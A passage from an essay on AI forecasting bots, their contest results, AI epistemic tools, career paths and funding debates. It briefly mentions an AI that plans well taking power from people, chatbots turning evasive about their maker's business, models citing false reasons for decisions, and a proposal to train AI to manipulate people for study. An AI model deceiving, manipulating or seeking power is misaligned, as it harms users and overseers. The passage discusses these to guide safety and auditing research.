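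Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which people and machines enter individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won before. Luck plays a larger part in who wins a contest like this than in a comparison between teams.

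A third source of evidence is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes them good. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. The criticism doesn't explain the Metaculus results, though, because the professionals there were forecasting at the same time as the bots and could discuss the questions.

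Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems are repeating market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates in which the AI relied heavily on the market and did no better than it. A system that forecasts this way is accurate, but decision-makers could look up the market prices themselves, and the system would be of little help on questions that have no market.

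In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that chance limits how well anyone can do and that skilled people are already near that limit. The Cup result counts against this prediction, but the team results don't contradict it, since the bots have caught up with the professionals without passing them, and many of the teams' questions weren't geopolitical. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bot team's score should stay near zero in future seasons.

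The case for AI advice doesn't depend on who is right in that argument. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A bot that only matched them would make such forecasts available to many people who could never have afforded them.

### What made the bots better?

No experiment has cleanly separated the effects of general progress in AI from those of dedicated work on forecasting, which is mostly scaffolding, the software that guides a model's research and combines its answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot with one fixed prompt came 2nd out of 96. In spring 2026, the best simple bot came 18th out of 173. Its lower rank could reflect competitors' better scaffolding or their newer models. It used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey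 used the newer GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4 was also the feature most strongly correlated with success, although the correlation wasn't statistically significant. In all eight comparisons between the same model at different reasoning settings, the one told to reason more did better. This fits the "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation tend to beat hand-built ones.

An earlier Metaculus survey found that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses frontier models. Most likely, general progress in AI closed most of the gap between bots and people, while scaffolding determines which bots perform best.

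Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind specialised forecasters. If that is right, dedicated work can bring an ability forward by enough time to matter in the invented example above. But for-profit start-ups already do much of this work, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026, so one more person building a bot to predict next quarter's events would probably change very little.

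### From next month to the next decade

The bots have proved themselves on questions that resolve within months, a period in which most things stay the same. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved "no", and the prompt for Metaculus's own bots included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for forecasting petrol prices, but it could be terrible advice for forecasting a decade in which AI automates most research, and we couldn't detect this problem from a bot's record on short-term questions.

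Strategic questions are often conditional as well. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A minister choosing between two policies has the same problem.

Short-range success is still some evidence of long-range skill, because both require finding relevant precedents and weighing conflicting reports. But Shulman thinks that while most predictive ability will come with general progress, longer-term forecasts are an exception, because developers have to train and test them differently. Long-term forecasting seems the best opening for people who want to add something that companies won't, because customers will be slower to pay for a forecast about 2040 than for one about next month. The people doing this work will also have to wait to find out whether it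 succeeded.

### When AI can build the tools

Everything so far assumes that people do most of the building. *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), by Forethought, considers what happens when AI does it. In 2024, weak models were the main obstacle to useful epistemic tools. By 2026, Forethought thought that existing models were good enough for many of these tools, but that nobody had put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more research and software development, anyone with a large enough computing budget will be able to build them quickly.

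The scarce resources would then be computing power, trust, adoption, and ways to tell whether a tool is right. Forecasting is the easy case because bots can build a public track record and investors are already interested. Tools that track misinformation are more worrying. For now, building a good one takes editorial judgment and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of both. Automation would reduce that advantage because propagandists can also buy computing power.

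Hobbyists' success in the Metaculus contest suggests that forecasting doesn't yet require a large budget, but it also fits the claim that building the tools is becoming the easy part. If so, much of today's software will soon be obsolete, while some slower work will keep its value. For example, people could record how researchers argue through a problem, so that later systems can learn from the records. AI labour might not speed this up much, because the discussions have to happen first.

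Early tools may also matter because of the habits they create. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use, so a mediocre fact-checker that arrives first could be hard to displace, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought argues against holding back until the tools are better, because some tool will come first anyway, and it could be worse if the people who worry about misplaced trust left the field to those who don't.

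## Who should work on this, on what, and what could go wrong?

Advocates of this work disagree about how many people should do it. Forethought thinks about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on helpful AI tools, and that this share could easily exceed half once the tools become important. 80,000 Hours would like to see a few hundred people working in the area. It rates the area "sometimes recommended" and lists it under "emerging priorities", separate from core problems such as engineered pandemics.

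The estimates are closer than they look because they count different people. Forethought's 30% includes safety researchers who automate their own experiments and biologists who build pathogen detectors, while 80,000 Hours counts only people working on tools for better decisions. If 2,000 people worked on existential risk, Forethought's share would be 600, many of whom 80,000 Hours would not count.

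Forethought and 80,000 Hours disagree about how soon to commit. Forethought expects AI to do a growing share of all important work, so someone who steers AI towards useful tasks could direct far more labour than they could do themselves. It also thinks newcomers can work in parallel here, whereas people in politics compete for a small number of influential positions. 80,000 Hours puts more weight on what a newcomer would do. There are few jobs, nobody has tested the career paths, and it expects some projects to achieve very little and others to do harm. It hopes a few hundred careful people can find out whether more should join them, and says it may be underrating the area.

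The 80,000 Hours estimate is more useful than Forethought's for someone choosing a career. Forethought's figure is about how a community should divide its effort, and a person can act on it only if there is a project worth joining.

### Could this work speed up dangerous AI?

Training an AI system to forecast could make it better at planning, and a system that plans well might be able to take power from people. A successful forecasting product could also attract more investment in AI generally. 80,000 Hours replies that any such effect would be tiny compared with the billions that companies already invest, and that builders can choose safer tools, such as fact-checkers. It adds that some acceleration might be worth accepting if the tools greatly improved decisions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, similarly thought, in its *Request for Proposals*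 for AI forecasting and reasoning projects, that its grants were too small to matter much to AI progress and were mostly for uses of existing models.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on how far each date moves. In the earlier invented example, a risk-estimating tool arrived in month 15, three months after the dangerous system. Suppose extra work brings the tool forward by four months but also brings the dangerous system forward by two. The tool now arrives one month after the system instead of three, but everyone preparing in other ways has two fewer months.

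In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests that developers could improve AI's ability to understand the world without improving its ability to build things by as much. Understanding covers forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building covers software, robots, and AI and biological research. He sees four typical differences:

| | Building | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
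| Feedback | Tests soon show whether something works | Answers come late or never |
| Mathematics | Precise models are easier to make and more useful | Precise models help less |
| Scope | Work divides into specialised parts | Judgments combine messy evidence from many fields |
| Politics | Usually little political bias | Political bias often needs correcting |

Finnveden accepts that all four have exceptions, and he suspects, without being confident, that favouring understanding would make the world safer.

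The distinction does not hold for short-range forecasting, where answers arrive within days or weeks and a model can learn from them much as it learns from failed software tests. It is also weak in AI research, because choosing which experiment to run means predicting its result from incomplete evidence. Today's AI systems also need far more data than people do to learn most skills. If good judgment about wars or treaties requires learning from a few cases, research that achieves this would probably make AI better at nearly everything.

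It holds up better for work on long-range political questions and for methods of extracting knowledge already in a model. Finnveden applies the distinction to his own list of projects. Training models on artificial text might allow forecasting experiments that reach back a century, but he advises against working on it because it would advance AI capabilities in general too much.

The forecasting contests offer some reassurance, since general progress in AI seems to have improved the bots much more than work on bots has improved AI. Building another bot is therefore unlikely to do much harm or much good.

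### Could the tools help the wrong people?

A government planning to jail its opponents could ask a forecasting system which arrests would set off protests. A dominant firm could use a negotiation tool to work out how little its suppliers would accept. Forethought also worries that commitment tools, which would let a group bind itself in advance to carry out a threat, could start a race to extort others first.

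80,000 Hours replies that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misreading a situation or failing to find a deal. Its example of war is stronger than its example of polluted rivers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders often fight when a settlement would have left both sides better off, because they struggle to share information or make promises the other side can believe. But a company that dumps waste to save money usually knows what it is doing, and a better forecast might mainly help it avoid inspectors. It is also less reassuring that malicious people are uncommon when the danger is a coup, since one success could be enough.

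The other part of the reply is wide access. 80,000 Hours expects powerful groups to get better tools than everyone else unless somebody works to prevent it, and urges people in the field to do so. Finnveden wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time, so they can check one another.

Equal access to software would still leave large inequalities. A ministry could run a thousand times as many scenarios as an opposition party and feed in secret reports. Forethought warns that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political success, and so stay ahead. Wide access also gives the tools to conspirators, so it makes most sense for things that become more useful when everyone sees them, such as published forecasts and fact-checks. It is a weaker safeguard for tools that help one side plan in private.

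### Choosing a project

Because of these worries, and because companies may build the tools anyway, 80,000 Hours recommends projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to advance dangerous abilities, and that help good uses more than bad ones or resist misuse.

A bot that predicts share prices fails the first criterion, since traders already pay for it. A planning agent that pursues a government's strategic goals does poorly on the second and probably the third. A public test of whether chatbots give honest answers about their own makers does well on all three. Many projects are harder to judge. Long-range forecasting has few customers, for example, but a general method for doing it well might also produce better planning agents. 80,000 Hours admits that its criteria are much easier to state than to apply, and suggests getting help from other people before starting.

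### Measuring and training AI

Benchmarks, or standard tests of an ability, can influence developers for years because companies compete on them and can train against them. Finnveden also values them for showing AI companies and governments what is coming. Several benchmarks already measure forecasting accuracy, so Coefficient Giving asked anyone proposing another to explain why it would be better. It was more interested in tests of whether forecasts are relevant to a decision. For example, a forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax might help officials decide what to do, while learning that a candidate's chance of winning has risen from 45% to 60% wouldn't help most of them.

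Coefficient Giving also wanted tests of reasoning. In one, researchers change the factor a model cited to explain its answer. If a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's low income, but still refuses after researchers double that income, the explanation was probably false. This work requires machine learning and statistics, and a willingness to discard a test after months of work if it turns out to measure the wrong thing.

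AI systems that write and settle forecasting questions would provide far more material for testing and training forecasters. In 2024, Finnveden feared that models weren't quite good enough to make this easy, but they have improved a great deal since. The danger is that these systems will mostly produce questions that are easy to settle, with thousands about share prices and very few about whether a treaty is working. This work suits people who have forecasting experience and are precise about wording, because both sides of a loosely worded question can claim to have been right.

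Past-casting needs reliably dated text. Researchers can check whether a page appears in old web archives, read the date in its metadata, or ask a model to guess. Dating an article too early is worse than dating it too late. For a forecaster set in 2016, a 2018 article misdated to 2015 may give away the answer, while a 2015 article misdated to 2018 is only a lost source. Finnveden also wants small trials of training models on text in chronological order. Developers sometimes train on the same text several times, and it is unclear how they could do this without breaking the order. This is slow, unglamorous work for data engineers, and the largest experiments would need an AI company's cooperation.

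Scalable oversight means helping people check AI work that they can't fully judge. Finnveden imagines an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop excellent theories about the economy, but its developers would see only a list of prices. Researchers could test which kinds of explanation help people reach the truth and which mislead them. Tom Davidson has proposed training AI systems to manipulate people in experiments, so that researchers can study manipulation techniques and learn to detect them.

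Such experiments take time when they involve forecasts, because participants already know how past events turned out, so researchers have to wait for new ones. Finnveden thinks results from technical subjects may not carry over to political ones. Someone who can spot a flaw in code with an AI's help may still be fooled about the effects of an agreement with China. The field therefore needs experimental psychologists as well as machine learning researchers.

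### Audits, companies and governments

Carl Shulman's proposal that political rivals check the same AI adviser would create work for independent auditors. Finnveden suggests that auditors publish the share of a chatbot's statements that are true, debatable or false, and report whether it contradicts itself with different audiences. They could also look for changes in tone, such as a chatbot that answers most questions directly but becomes evasive about its maker's business.

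Forethought thinks small organisations with good incentives may do more by testing tools publicly than by building them, because testing is cheaper and can push richer developers to improve. Organisations that do this need technical skill and enough independence to publish results their friends won't like. They should also hire people with different politics, or people who don't share their views will have an easy reason to ignore them.

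80,000 Hours points out that start-ups need designers, operations staff and people who find out what decision-makers want, as well as engineers. Founders have to cope with ambiguity, judge well which product to build, and be willing to drop a project if a large company starts doing it better. 80,000 Hours recommends building a network in AI safety and discussing specific ideas before founding anything. People who aren't ready can learn the same skills at almost any technology company that does no harm.

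Finnveden would like some of this work to happen inside AI companies. Their leaders will make many of the decisions he most wants to inform, and their unreleased models may eventually be far better than the tools available outside. An employee could also argue for spending computing power on forecasts and strategic analysis. They would need technical credibility, the patience to win internal arguments, and a willingness to accept that their work may also speed up the company's AI development. Outsiders can try a weaker version by developing tools in consultation with company staff.

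Will MacAskill expects privacy and purchasing rules to delay AI advice in government, and someone needs to deal with those rules, preferably before an emergency. Finnveden tentatively thinks developers should improve the tools elsewhere first, but he would welcome an earlier attempt by someone who knows government well. 80,000 Hours suggests joining an agency and keeping up with the technology while there. This is probably the best route for people who like institutions and can explain a probability to a busy minister, though they may wait years for an opening.

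### Who hires and who pays?

Likely employers include forecasting organisations such as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, start-ups that build forecasting systems, and AI companies, some of which have scalable oversight teams. 80,000 Hours advertises openings on its job board but says there are not many concrete opportunities, so it stresses founding projects.

Funding became less certain in 2026. Coefficient Giving had planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, typically through grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. Applications closed on 6 February. Less than three weeks later, the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through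 other programmes, including one on transformative AI. A notice from a University of Washington research centre also lists AI for epistemics and forecasting among the subjects for which the funder would support courses, fellowships and events (CSDE, *Coefficient Giving*, 2026).

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new projects, ran a 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* from July to October 2025. It offered $25,000–$50,000 to people piloting epistemic and coordination tools. In a later reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, an organiser wrote that several of the projects were continuing, some with FLF's support, but that the foundation hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships. The projects' survival for a few months is a modest success, but it doesn't yet show that they have changed any important decision.

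In 2026, FLF ran a competition for ways of using AI to investigate disputed questions and produce a record that others could check and extend. The test cases were the origins of COVID-19, whether a particle collider might create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. Such records might help with questions like the origins of COVID-19, where six statistical analyses of the same evidence, done after a long public debate, gave answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. On 1 October FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards and said it was still investing in the area. Competitions like this let people try the work without leaving their jobs.

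### Is forecasting worth the money?

Marcus Abramovitch, the most prominent recent critic of funding for forecasting, spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold and made a five-figure sum on another site. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he estimates that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He thinks this spending has achieved little.

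Abramovitch compares forecasting to blockchain, another tool whose fans went looking for problems it might solve. Other charitable programmes have got hens out of cages or saved lives from malaria, but he sees almost no cases where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. He argues that if forecasts were so useful, donors would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and software. He also thinks forecasting attracts a certain kind of person because it is a game that feels like work, and moving a market from 57% to 53% is satisfying even if nobody will use the number. An older essay, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, makes the related complaint that a forecasting prize can draw people away from looking for solutions.

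The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. He conceded that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research, but said the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. All of these people earn their living from forecasting, and outsiders can't check the confidential cases.

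A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge defended funding forecasting because he hoped the process would make people ask clear questions and find out exactly where they disagree. He saw little point in paying for more precision, since he doubted that any important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. If he is right, an official who gets a forecast from an AI in ten seconds misses the main benefit. A tool that made officials state their own estimates first might preserve some of it.

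AI weakens the complaint about cost. The institute's head expects good forecasts to become more than a hundred times cheaper, and thinks officials will be able to add confidential documents and get a detailed explanation of each answer. But cheap forecasts can still go unread. One commenter on the essay said that the institute's defence would have little left without its arguments about AI, and concluded that forecasting should compete with other AI safety work for money. The institute's head broadly agreed with the comparison.

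Abramovitch is right to ask for examples of decisions that changed, and advocates have produced few. His essay is mainly about forecasting platforms and markets, so it gives little reason to doubt honesty audits or scalable oversight. It does suggest a better way to start a forecasting project, by finding someone with a hard decision and asking what they need to know. A researcher who works on a platform for social science forecasts told him that most organisations interested in forecasts would never do anything substantive with them. She is planning a randomised trial of whether forecasts affect decisions in her field.
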